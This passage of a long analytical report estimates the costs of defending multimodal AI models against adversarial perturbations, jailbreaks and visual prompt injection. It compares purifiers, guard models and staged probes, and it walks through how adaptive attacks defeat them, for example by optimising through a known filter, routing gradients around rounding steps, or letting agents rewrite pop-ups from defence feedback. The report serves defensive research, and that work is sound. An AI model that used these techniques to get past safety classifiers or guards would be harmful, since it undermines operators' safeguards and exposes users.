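| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | A few milliseconds | Less than $1 |
| Learned purification | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 1.1–2.3 seconds | $9,000–$18,800 |
| Randomised smoothing | Takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies | Depends on the hardware | $230,000 |
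| Guard model | Judges whether the content breaks a rule | About 0.04–0.6 seconds | $2,000 |

The JPEG figure assumes 5 milliseconds on a processor core that rents for 5 cents an hour. The purification figures combine published running times with the H100's price. The other two figures assume a model with 8 billion parameters. Only the guard's figure includes the earlier tenfold allowance for idle hardware and inefficient code.

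### Simple transformations

JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Adversarial perturbations consist partly of fine patterns, so compression removes some of the attack. Other transformations blur the picture or reduce the number of colours.

Jia and colleagues also tested six input defences on six commercial models, with 100 image pairs per model. The table gives mean success rates for their attack and the older one by Li and colleagues.

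| Defence | What it does | Newer attack | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | Discards fine detail | 80.3% | 64.0% |
| 4-bit colour | Leaves 16 levels per colour instead of 256 | 77.8% | 60.5% |
| Total-variation minimisation | Smooths the picture but keeps strong edges | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the picture with a neural network | 61.8% | 39.3% |
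| Median filter | Replaces each pixel with the median of a 3-by-3 area | 60.5% | 38.2% |
| DISCO | Predicts clean pixels with a neural network | 58.7% | 38.2% |

When each attempt with the newer attack costs 40 cents, JPEG compression raises the cost of a success from 47 to 50 cents. DISCO, the best purifier in the test, raises it to 68 cents.

The result for 4-bit colour was weak because the attack could shift each value by up to 16 units, and the 16 colour levels are only 17 units apart. Many shifted values therefore round to a neighbouring level instead of the original one.

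The median filter needs no neural network and did almost as well as DISCO. With 600 image pairs in total, the gap of 1.8 percentage points could easily be chance. But these success rates don't measure damage to ordinary pictures, and a median filter can erase the thin strokes of small print.

Jia and colleagues do not describe adapting their attack to the six defences, so an attacker who knew which defence was in use would probably do better. For example, if the operator uses a median filter, the attacker can apply the same filter at every step of the optimisation, before the surrogates process the picture, and look for a perturbation that survives it. This adds almost no computation. Jain and colleagues also report that such preprocessing typically gives only partial protection against adaptive attackers.

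To detect attacks with feature squeezing, the operator compares the model's predictions before and after transforming the input and treats a large difference as a warning. The transformation takes little compute, but running the model twice roughly doubles the cost of a request.

### Learned purification

The purifiers in the cost table use a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into pictures. They add enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then use the model to remove the noise. The result is a plausible picture, but small details may differ from the original.

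*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that one such method, DiffPure, took 2.3 seconds per image on an A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, while the paper's own method, DiffCAP, took 1.1 seconds. DiffCAP adds noise in small steps and stops when another step barely changes the image encoder's output, so the diffusion model has less noise to remove. At the H100's price, which overstates the cost of an A100, DiffCAP costs 0.09 cents per image. A service with 10 million images a day would need about 127 A100s running continuously.

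The table shows how often an open model, LLaVA-1.5, answered questions correctly with each defence. The attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the defence, and ε was 4/255.

| Defence | General questions, clean | General questions, attacked | Text in pictures, clean | Text in pictures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Trainable JPEG layer | 68.8% | 45.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% |
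| DiffPure | 67.3% | 66.0% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 70.3% | 68.5% | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffCAP restored most of the lost accuracy on attacked images, but it also made the model worse at reading text in clean ones. If all 10 million daily images were clean and contained text to read, a loss of 8.8 percentage points would mean 880,000 extra mistakes. At one cent each, they would cost $8,800 a day, about as much as the computing.

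The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that approximated the purifier's gradients and averaged over its random noise. The protected model still answered 66.9 per cent of general questions correctly with ε at 8/255. But the attacks in this test seem to have been weak. The standard attack left the unprotected model with 23.4 per cent correct, while in the main test a perturbation half as large had left it with none.

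A correction to another purifier, *CLIPure* (2025), shows how misleading a weak test can be. CLIPure cleans the encoder's output vector instead of the pixels. Its faster version added only 14 per cent to the encoder's running time, while DiffPure took about 6,000 times as long as the encoder. The faster version also appeared to classify 91.1 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

The researchers later found that a software setting had prevented the test attack from computing gradients through the purification step. Accuracy was 3.32 per cent against an attack that uses only queries. A slower version, which took 28 times as long as the encoder alone, averaged about 59 per cent accuracy against queries over 13 datasets, but its accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent when the attacker approximated the missing gradients. An operator who relied on the original results would have had almost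 no protection against an informed attacker.

Video takes longer to purify. *VideoPure* (2025) reports 8.5 seconds on an RTX 3090 for its own method, which had an average defence rate of 82.3 per cent. The fastest alternative took 3.0 seconds but reached only 49.8 per cent. At the H100's price, 8.5 seconds costs 0.7 cents.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size would change the model's answer. The operator makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under the noise, no change with a total size below

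R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture.

If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the operator can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which makes R about 2.5σ. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a σ of 0.25 is already heavy noise, and it gives an R of about 0.62. Using 10,000 copies raises R only to 0.80.

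An attack that changes each of a picture's 150,528 numbers by 16/255 has a total size of about 24, roughly 40 times the guaranteed limit. Even changing every number by 1/255 gives a total size of 1.5, which is above the limit. The guarantee therefore does not cover the attacks on commercial models described earlier, although the noise might still disrupt them.

Running 1,000 copies of an image through the model with 8 billion parameters costs at least 2.3 cents, more than twice the assumed price of sending the image. If the operator needs only an encoder with 304 million parameters, the cost falls to about 0.07 cents per image, or $7,200 a day for 10 million images. The vote also requires answers that can match exactly, so the method works better for asking whether a picture shows a weapon than for requesting a description. Jain and colleagues report that researchers have begun to extend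 these guarantees to vision-language models.

### Guard models

Most guard models check whether a request or an answer breaks the operator's rules and do not check for perturbations. If an altered photograph of a dog makes the main model report a bicycle, even a perfect guard would let both the photograph and the answer through, because neither breaks the rules. Guards are mainly useful against jailbreaks and some hidden instructions.

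A guard that accepts images has its own image encoder, which the same kind of perturbation may mislead. If the guard's weights are public, an attacker can add the guard to the surrogate models used to craft the perturbation.

OpenAI has published one of the few overhead figures that include images. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety reasoning model used as much as 16 per cent of total computing in some launches. This model checks text and the output of OpenAI's image generator and its video generator, Sora 2, but the company gives no separate figure for each. The related models it has released openly accept only text, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists the smaller one at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. At those prices, a check with 700 input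 tokens and 200 tokens of reasoning would cost about 0.01 cents, half the amount assumed for the guard in the first table.

Anthropic's figures are lower but apply to text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guards that added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a newer version that adds about 1 per cent to the cost and has a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Because that model is large, the same guard would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small one.

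The new design probably explains only part of the drop in refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the newer version, reports a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent for a previous-generation system.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents guard models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that check text, images, video and audio. These models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which adds tokens and delay. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a faster guard for text and images that checks a response while the main model is still producing it.

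The delay depends on whether the main model waits for the guard. In *SentGuard* (2026), a text guard takes 36 milliseconds per check, and an average response has 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Stopping the model for every check adds 0.58 seconds to the response, but letting it write the next chunk during each check adds only 0.036 seconds, as long as the model writes fewer than about 280 tokens a second. A guard for audio may need several steps. For example, the system in *AudioGuard* (2026) combines speech recognition with separate checks of sound and text.

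### One hundred attacks among 10 million images

Suppose a service receives about 10 million images a day, 100 of which are attacks. A detector that catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless images would flag about 100,000 harmless images a day. Only about one in 1,100 flagged images would be an attack.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per day | Cost per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
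| Computing | 0.02 cents per image | $2,000 | $22 |
| False refusals | $1 each, if the service blocks every flagged image | $100,000 | $1,111 |
| Human review | 30 seconds per flagged image, at $20 an hour | $16,700 | $185 |

The operator can send flagged images to reviewers instead of blocking them, which replaces most of the cost of false refusals with the cost of review. Reviewing them takes about 830 hours a day, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts, and honest customers have to wait for a decision. Reviewers also need to see the model's answer, because the altered photograph alone looks like an ordinary picture of a dog.

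If the detector had a false alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, the same as the refusal rate of Anthropic's text guard, it would wrongly flag 5,000 images a day. Refusing them would cost $5,000, and reviewing them would cost about $830. But that guard screens only for a narrow range of content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a detector for every kind of image attack may not achieve such a low rate.

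The ratio also improves when attacks are more common. With 10,000 attacks a day instead of 100, the 1 per cent detector would wrongly flag about 10 harmless images per attack.

### Checking only suspicious inputs

Operators can cut the computing bill by running a cheap filter on everything and an expensive check only on what the filter flags. If the filter costs c₁ per image, the second check costs c₂ and the filter passes on a share r of all images, the average cost is

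c₁ + r × c₂.

Suppose the second check costs 0.02 cents per image. A first filter that costs a third as much and sends 10 per cent of images on to the second check lowers the daily bill from $2,000 to $867. A nearly free filter that sends on 5.5 per cent lowers it to $110. The same filter would cut the daily bill for DiffCAP from $9,000 to about $500 and avoid the delay and loss of detail for the other 94.5 per cent of images.

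These shares come from the two staged systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The filter that adds almost no computation is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already produces. In their example, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier research in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more computation than the probe alone.

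| System | Computing, previous generation = 100 | Refusals in real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One large classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Staging accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. An updated large classifier alone cut computation by a factor of 3, and staging and other changes account for the remaining factor of 1.8. The vulnerability rates are also rough, because they come from 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries.

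Refusals hardly changed when Cunningham and colleagues put the small classifier in front of the large one. A first filter prevents a false refusal only if it clears an honest request that the second check would have blocked. In the example with 10 million images, suppose the second check is the detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent, and it receives 5.5 per cent of the images. If its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, false refusals fall from 100,000 to 5,500 a day. If both stages misjudge the same images, there could still be 100,000. Using two stages therefore reliably reduces computing costs, the smallest item in the earlier table, but may do little about false refusals. An operator could spend some of the savings on a more accurate second check. Even if that check cost five times as much, the daily bill would be only $550.

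An adaptive attacker needs to get past only one of the two stages. If the filter sends 95 per cent of attacks to the second check, which catches 90 per cent of those, the system catches 85.5 per cent. If the attacker gets half the attacks past the filter, the system catches 45 per cent, and even a perfect second check would raise this only to 50. The operator can make the filter more sensitive, but sending half of all images to the second check would raise the computing bill from $110 to $1,000 a day.

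Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. That argument may be weaker for images, since transfer attacks change the vectors that the image encoder passes to the language model. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on text. Even there, expert testers outside the bug bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

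An attacker can also trigger the second stage deliberately. If the attacker pays $100 in API fees to send 10,000 harmless but suspicious-looking images, checking them all again with a guard model costs the operator only $2, but sending them all to a human reviewer costs about $1,670.

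## Labour, and what happens when each side responds to the other

The operator has to commit to a defence first, so attackers can study it before they act. This gives attackers an advantage with text as well as with images and sound. When an attacker finds a way around the defence, the operator has to repair it, and the attackers start again.

Skilled labour again accounts for most of the cost. An hour of expert work at the assumed rate of $125 costs as much as computing about 320 adversarial images at 39 cents each.

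### How long a break takes

In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2020), a security researcher, filmed himself defeating a defence for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted. The defence planted "trapdoors" in the classifier to steer attacks towards a pattern that a detector could recognise. Carlini had never seen the defence's code. He spent 26 minutes on setup and 17 on writing a standard attack and checking its results. The detector was doing worse than random guessing after 72 minutes, and by 142 minutes it almost always rated the attacked pictures as less suspicious than the clean ones.

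The whole session took two and a half hours, or about $310 at the assumed rate. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) gives six months as an example of how long someone might spend building a defence. That would cost about $125,000, or 400 times as much.

Carlini told The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *The Adversarial Mind*, that one break in 2024 took him "an hour or 2". Few attackers would be this fast, because he has broken so many image defences that he mostly looks for a familiar mistake. His work with three colleagues gives a higher estimate. They broke thirteen defences in two months, and if all four worked full time, each break cost about $13,000, including the time they spent writing up the results.

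### The record for images

More than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples have proved ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*. They include the thirteen that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The developers of ten of these thirteen had tried adaptive attacks, but the attacks were too weak.

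Many of these defences made the gradient useless without making the model more robust. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the backward pass returns zero for every pixel and projected gradient descent fails. But perturbations that fool the model still exist, and the attacker can find them by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and leaving it out of the backward pass.

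Carlini partly blames incentives, since a researcher who breaks their own defence has nothing to publish. An operator has more reason to test its defence, because a broken one costs the business money.

The literature may make defences look weaker than they are, because researchers rarely publish failed attacks. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, within the limits described earlier.

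### The record for text

The broadest recent test of adaptive attacks concerns text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and others against hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

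Two defences that only changed the model's prompt had allowed as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of known attacks, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Adapting the attacks also raised their success rate against a model trained to resist hidden instructions from 2 to 96 per cent. Adapted attacks got past the most resistant of four filters 71 per cent of the time.

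Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked models with text. Together, the participants succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. For image attacks, an expert writes a program once, and it then finds perturbations far more reliably than a person could. Labour is therefore mostly a fixed cost for image attacks, but may recur with each new text attack.

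The results do not show what it costs to break a defence. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power, and argued that a defence offers no fundamental security if a GPU cluster can overcome it in 24 hours. Using eight H100s for that long costs $566, which would deter some attackers. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, makes the related point that when attackers have experts' feedback and a defence's internal scores, their success proves that the defence can be broken in principle, but is weaker evidence of how it would perform in practice.

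### Agents that break image defences

AI can do a growing share of the attacker's programming. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) broke a published image defence without writing any of the attack code. He told GPT-4 what to implement, and it sometimes wrote the code faster than he could have. But he still had to decide how to attack the defence.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether an agent can break a defence without human help. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that perturbs each image by no more than a fixed amount, ε. The attack succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on the perturbed images falls below half its accuracy on clean images. Of the 75 defences, 51 come from real research code and 24 from a course whose teachers rewrote them to be easy to study.

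In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 real defences. In the conference version, from later that year, an ensemble of agents broke 87 per cent of the exercises and 37 per cent of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 per cent of the real defences.

Most failures had more to do with software than with attack theory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the form it needed, could compute gradients through only 22, and broke 11. No model in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Giving the agents a paper that described a working attack made little difference. There appear to be no published results for 2026 models, but coding agents have improved a great deal since these tests, so current ones would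 probably break more than 37 per cent.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, model fees were $0.51 per defence attempted, or about $4 per real defence broken. The agents also needed 24 to 56 hours on one small GPU, apparently for all 75 defences together. Pricing those hours at the H100's rate, which is too high for this chip, brings the total to between $12 and $23 per defence broken. OpenAI's o1 cost $3.74 per attempt and broke only three real defences, so its fees alone were about $64 per real defence broken.

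These averages do not mean that an attacker can break any chosen defence for $23, because an agent that cannot get a particular defence to run may fail no matter how many times it tries.

AI agents can also improve the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) report that an agent outperformed existing attack algorithms for text models, mostly by recombining their parts.

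Even a small model can adapt some attacks to get past a defence. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed deceptive pop-ups on web pages that AI agents read partly or wholly from screenshots. The pop-ups used ordinary words and layouts, not pixel perturbations. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rewrote each pop-up using feedback from the defence, with at most ten tries per page. Against one detector, SnapGuard, the attack's success rate rose from 15.9 to 80.6 per cent on agents that receive a list of the page's buttons and links as well as the screenshot.

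### A simple model of breaks and repairs

Suppose each break costs the attacker b, each repair costs the operator r, and a repair lasts t days before the operator has to make another. Their yearly costs are

operator: 365 × r/t

attacker: 365 × b/t.

Both sides pay once per round, so the operator spends more than the attacker whenever r is greater than b, regardless of t. A longer t reduces what both sides spend.

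The earlier estimate for lightly hardening an image encoder was $20,500. If each repair costs that much and each break costs $310, the operator spends 66 times as much as the attacker. With a new repair every 90 days, the operator spends about $83,000 a year and the attacker about $1,300.

Repairs can also have side effects that cost money every day. If g is the daily cost of the extra computing and false refusals, the operator pays

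365 × (r/t + g)

a year, which is more than the attacker pays when r + gt is greater than b. The false refusals in the first worked example, at $10,000 a month, would add $120,000 a year. That is more than the repairs themselves.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger side effect when they retrained a detector on their attack pages. The attack's success rate on the original pages fell from about 90 per cent to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 to 38.9 per cent for agents that see only screenshots, and to 76.7 per cent for those that also receive the list of buttons and links. The zero does not cover attack pages adapted to the retrained detector.

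An operator can spend far more than the attacker and still make attacks unprofitable. If a working attack costs $310 to develop and earns $100 a day, the attacker recovers the cost after about three days, so a repair within two days leaves the attacker with a loss. If automation lowers the development cost to $20, the operator has less than five hours to make the repair before the attacker breaks even.

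### What automation changes

Automation can make both breaks and repairs cheaper, but it can also shorten the time a repair lasts. The table compares four cases, leaving out g. The $20 figure for a break is based on the AutoAdvExBench costs above, but the repair times and the cost of an automated repair are assumptions.

| Case | Break (b) | Repair (r) | Repair lasts (t) | Operator's yearly cost | Attacker's yearly cost |
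|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work on both sides | $310 | $20,500 | 90 days | $83,000 | $1,300 |
| Only attacks are automated | $20 | $20,500 | 9 days | $831,000 | $800 |
| Attacks and repairs are automated | $20 | $2,050 | 9 days | $83,000 | $800 |
| Both are automated, and the operator tests each repair before release | $310 | $4,050 | 90 days | $16,000 | $1,300 |

In the third case, each repair costs a tenth as much as in the first, but the operator saves nothing because it needs repairs ten times as often. If some part of a repair, such as human approval or a staged release, did not become cheaper, the operator would pay more than in the first case.

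The last case assumes that the operator runs 100 automated attacks at $20 each on every repair and fixes whatever they find. Attackers then need an expert again, and the repair lasts 90 days. This is the most favourable outcome, but automated tests may miss weaknesses that a different agent finds a week later, and fixing one weakness can expose another. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of ordinary software, notes that a repair may stop the original exploit but fail against the next attack.

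### What raises the attacker's labour

Operators can test a model before release to find weaknesses before attackers do, and can pay outsiders to help. Developers have made some recent models harder to attack, at least with hidden instructions. On one benchmark reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.9 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark measured effort in attempts rather than hours of work, and its results do not show how much of the improvement came from testing.

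An operator who runs the model has another advantage in central patching, because a single repair protects every customer and can disable an attack for everyone who uses it. If 100 attackers each had to spend $310 to find their own break, they would together spend $31,000 per round, more than the operator's $20,500. But if they share a working method, only one of them has to pay. A developer who has released a model's weights cannot patch the copies that others have downloaded.

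Attacks that work on only one kind of request are less useful to share. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, and described a known jailbreak as potentially narrow. If so, attackers have to do more work for each new kind of request. However, this is the company's own assessment, and it does not include how many hours attackers need.

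Keeping a defence's design private also helps, but how much depends on the defence. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that chose one of five products on a shop page. The attacker visibly altered the photograph of a wrong product (ε = 64/255). The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 attacked pages.

| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
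|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same purifier, stronger setting | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The informed attack started from the uninformed one and ran 60 more optimisation steps through the defence. A stronger attack could lower the figures in the last column further. The stronger purifier setting depended less on secrecy, but it reduced accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the weaker setting.

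An attacker can also prepare for a defence without knowing its exact settings. In another test by Lin and colleagues, an agent answered questions about text in photographs after JPEG compression. Its accuracy fell from 70.6 to 58.5 per cent when the researchers added an attack designed to survive a wider range of compression levels. Keeping the defence secret gave little protection for one of the text defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Their automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about the defence and 95 per cent with it.

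Failed attacks leave logs, which an operator can use to close accounts or find weaknesses before an attacker succeeds. None of these studies measured how many hours of work this adds for attackers. But attackers can practise on another model first, which would leave the operator no failed attempts to learn from before the first successful attack. Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B and used them, unchanged, on agents built on two other models with the same defences. Average success rates ranged from 84 to 95 per cent, depending on the model and type of agent.

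## Whether continuous inputs make defence expensive by nature

Images and sound give attackers an advantage that text does not, because a program can shift every pixel or sound sample slightly in the most harmful direction at once. In the most direct comparison with text, this made a jailbreak about 2.7 times cheaper to compute, saving roughly two cents. But attackers can also break text models for a cent or two, so most of the cost of defence must have other causes.

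### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to something that even the simplest classifiers share. A linear model multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total decides the label. An attacker who wants to raise the total and may change each number by at most ε adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the same way, and the score shifts by

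ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Random noise that adds or subtracts ε at each number mostly cancels out. Its typical effect, measured as a standard deviation, is

ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

For an input of n numbers, if all the weights are the same size, the attacker's shift is √n times the typical shift from noise. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is 388. Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second has 160,000 numbers, so its ratio is 400. If the weights follow a bell curve instead, the ratios are about 310 and 319.

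Suppose each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, colour values run from 0 to 1, and ε is 8/255. The attacker can shift the score by 47, while random noise typically shifts it by 0.12. If the model gives a picture a score of 5, the attacker can bring it to zero by changing each colour value by 0.0033, which is less than one of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general condition that a small perturbation is enough when the score is small compared with the size of the weights.

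Because random noise cancels out, training on it gives little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network misread 89.4 per cent of attacked pictures after ordinary training, 86 to 90 per cent after training with random noise, and 17.9 per cent after training on worst-case perturbations.

The linear formula only roughly describes modern networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the adversarial direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the formula. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that deep networks, unlike linear models, can in principle represent functions that resist small changes to the input, though it is difficult to get training to find them.

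The ratio also depends on how many numbers the model relies on. A linear model that used only 100 pixels, all equally, would have a ratio of 10.

Continuity matters because it allows very small changes. If every pixel had to be pure black or pure white, the operator could undo any change of 8/255 by rounding. The 16-level rounding described earlier did little because its levels are too close together. Words are much further apart than colour levels, but a text attacker does not have to keep the changes small.

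### What robustness costs in theory

Theorists have shown that a robust model can need more data and more parameters than an ordinary one, and may have to give up some accuracy. They proved these results for simplified settings, so the results can't be used directly to work out what it would cost to defend a deployed model.

The result on data comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). It considers two classes of inputs, each scattered in a bell curve around its own centre, in a setting where a model can learn ordinary classification from a single example. According to the summary in *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the number of examples needed to learn robust classification grows with √d, where d is the number of values in each input. For the 224-by-224 picture, √d is about 388, though the theorem leaves out constant factors.

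The gap arises because one noisy example gives a slightly wrong weight for every pixel. On ordinary pictures these errors mostly cancel out, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

The factor of 388 is not a reliable guide to how much more data an operator would need, because real photographs do not form two bell curves and image encoders train on many examples, not one. The broader finding that robustness requires more data does fit experience, since the most robust ImageNet model described earlier used more than a billion web pictures.

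In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) compared the number of parameters a model needs to fit noisy training data with the number it needs to fit the same data smoothly. Fitting every example takes roughly as many parameters as there are examples. Fitting them smoothly, so that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output, takes d times as many, where d is the number of values in each input. For ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, with 150,528 values each, that is about 190 billion parameters, again ignoring constant factors.

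A model of that size would be expensive, but not impossibly so. With 256 image tokens per picture, one forward pass would cost about 0.02 cents by the earlier conversion, so processing 10 million pictures a month would cost about $2,000. One pass through ImageNet with ten-step adversarial training would cost about $8,400, and training would take many passes.

The theorem applies only to models that fit even the random errors in their training labels. Large image encoders are often trained on each of their billions of pictures only a few times and do not fit them all, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. It also assumes isoperimetry, which roughly means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption, but its bound for arbitrary data lacks the factor of d. *Does Order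 Matter* (2026) reports that later work extended the original law to common classification losses.

Even where the law applies, it gives only a minimum size, and a model above that minimum may not be robust. Ordinary training does not optimize for smoothness, and the large unhardened models discussed earlier were still vulnerable.

### Why accuracy suffers

More data and parameters might not recover the accuracy a model loses when it is made robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that in a simple setting a model cannot be both as accurate and as robust as possible.

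Suppose, for example, that a model can use one strong clue, which matches the correct label 95 per cent of the time and which an attacker cannot alter. It can also use 10,000 weak clues, each of which leans towards the correct label by 0.03 on average, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak clues gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can shift each weak clue by up to 0.06 (an ε of 0.06) can make them all lean the wrong way by 0.03 on average, which cuts accuracy to 0.1 per cent. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack. This robust model is therefore almost five percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs than one that adds up the weak clues, however much training data it has.

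It is less certain whether photographs work like this. People recognise most attacked photographs easily, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust at the usual values of ε. The trade-off in current models may come partly from the features they happen to learn.

Current models do show the trade-off, though. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a model's errors under attack into ordinary errors, which it makes anyway, and boundary errors, which appear only when someone perturbs the input. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) hardened an image tokenizer called UniTok with different values of ε and attacked it at 4/255. The table applies the division to their results, averaged over three image datasets.

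| ε used in training | Ordinary errors | Boundary errors | All errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 84.1% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 17.6% | 46.4% | 64.0% |
| 8/255 | 22.2% | 27.7% | 49.9% |
| 12/255 | 27.2% | 21.3% | 48.5% |
| 16/255 | 33.3% | 17.4% | 50.7% |

The first step, hardening at 4/255, added only 1.7 percentage points of ordinary errors and removed 37.7 points of boundary errors. Going from 8/255 to 16/255 added slightly more ordinary errors than the number of boundary errors it removed. A model trained at 16/255 would therefore make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than one trained at 8/255, with no extra protection against this attack.

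### Turning pictures into tokens

Converting pictures into discrete tokens, a possible remedy if continuity is the problem, did not by itself protect UniTok. UniTok computes vectors from the picture and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Before hardening, its accuracy under attack was zero even with ε at 2/255.

The conversion fails as a defence because it happens after the attacker has changed the pixels. A small change can push a vector closer to a different entry in the list, so the model receives a different token. The simplest attack from Bhagwatkar and colleagues pushes the vectors as far as possible from their original values, which doesn't require the list.

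Converting images into tokens makes jailbreaks somewhat harder. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, a family of open models that convert both text and pictures into tokens. The conversion includes a rounding step that gradients cannot pass through, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it and computed gradients through that network instead. One version of the attack succeeded on 71.3 per cent of harmful requests with the imitation in place and on 47.5 per cent with the real conversion restored. Another version's success rate fell from 70 per cent to zero.

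The study also compares text and image attacks on the same model. For text, Rando and colleagues used GCG, a search that adds 20 meaningless tokens to a request and improves them step by step. Because a token cannot change slightly, GCG uses the gradient only to suggest replacements and tries 512 candidates at each step. The image attack needs only one forward and one backward pass per step. Both attacks took about 100 steps to succeed.

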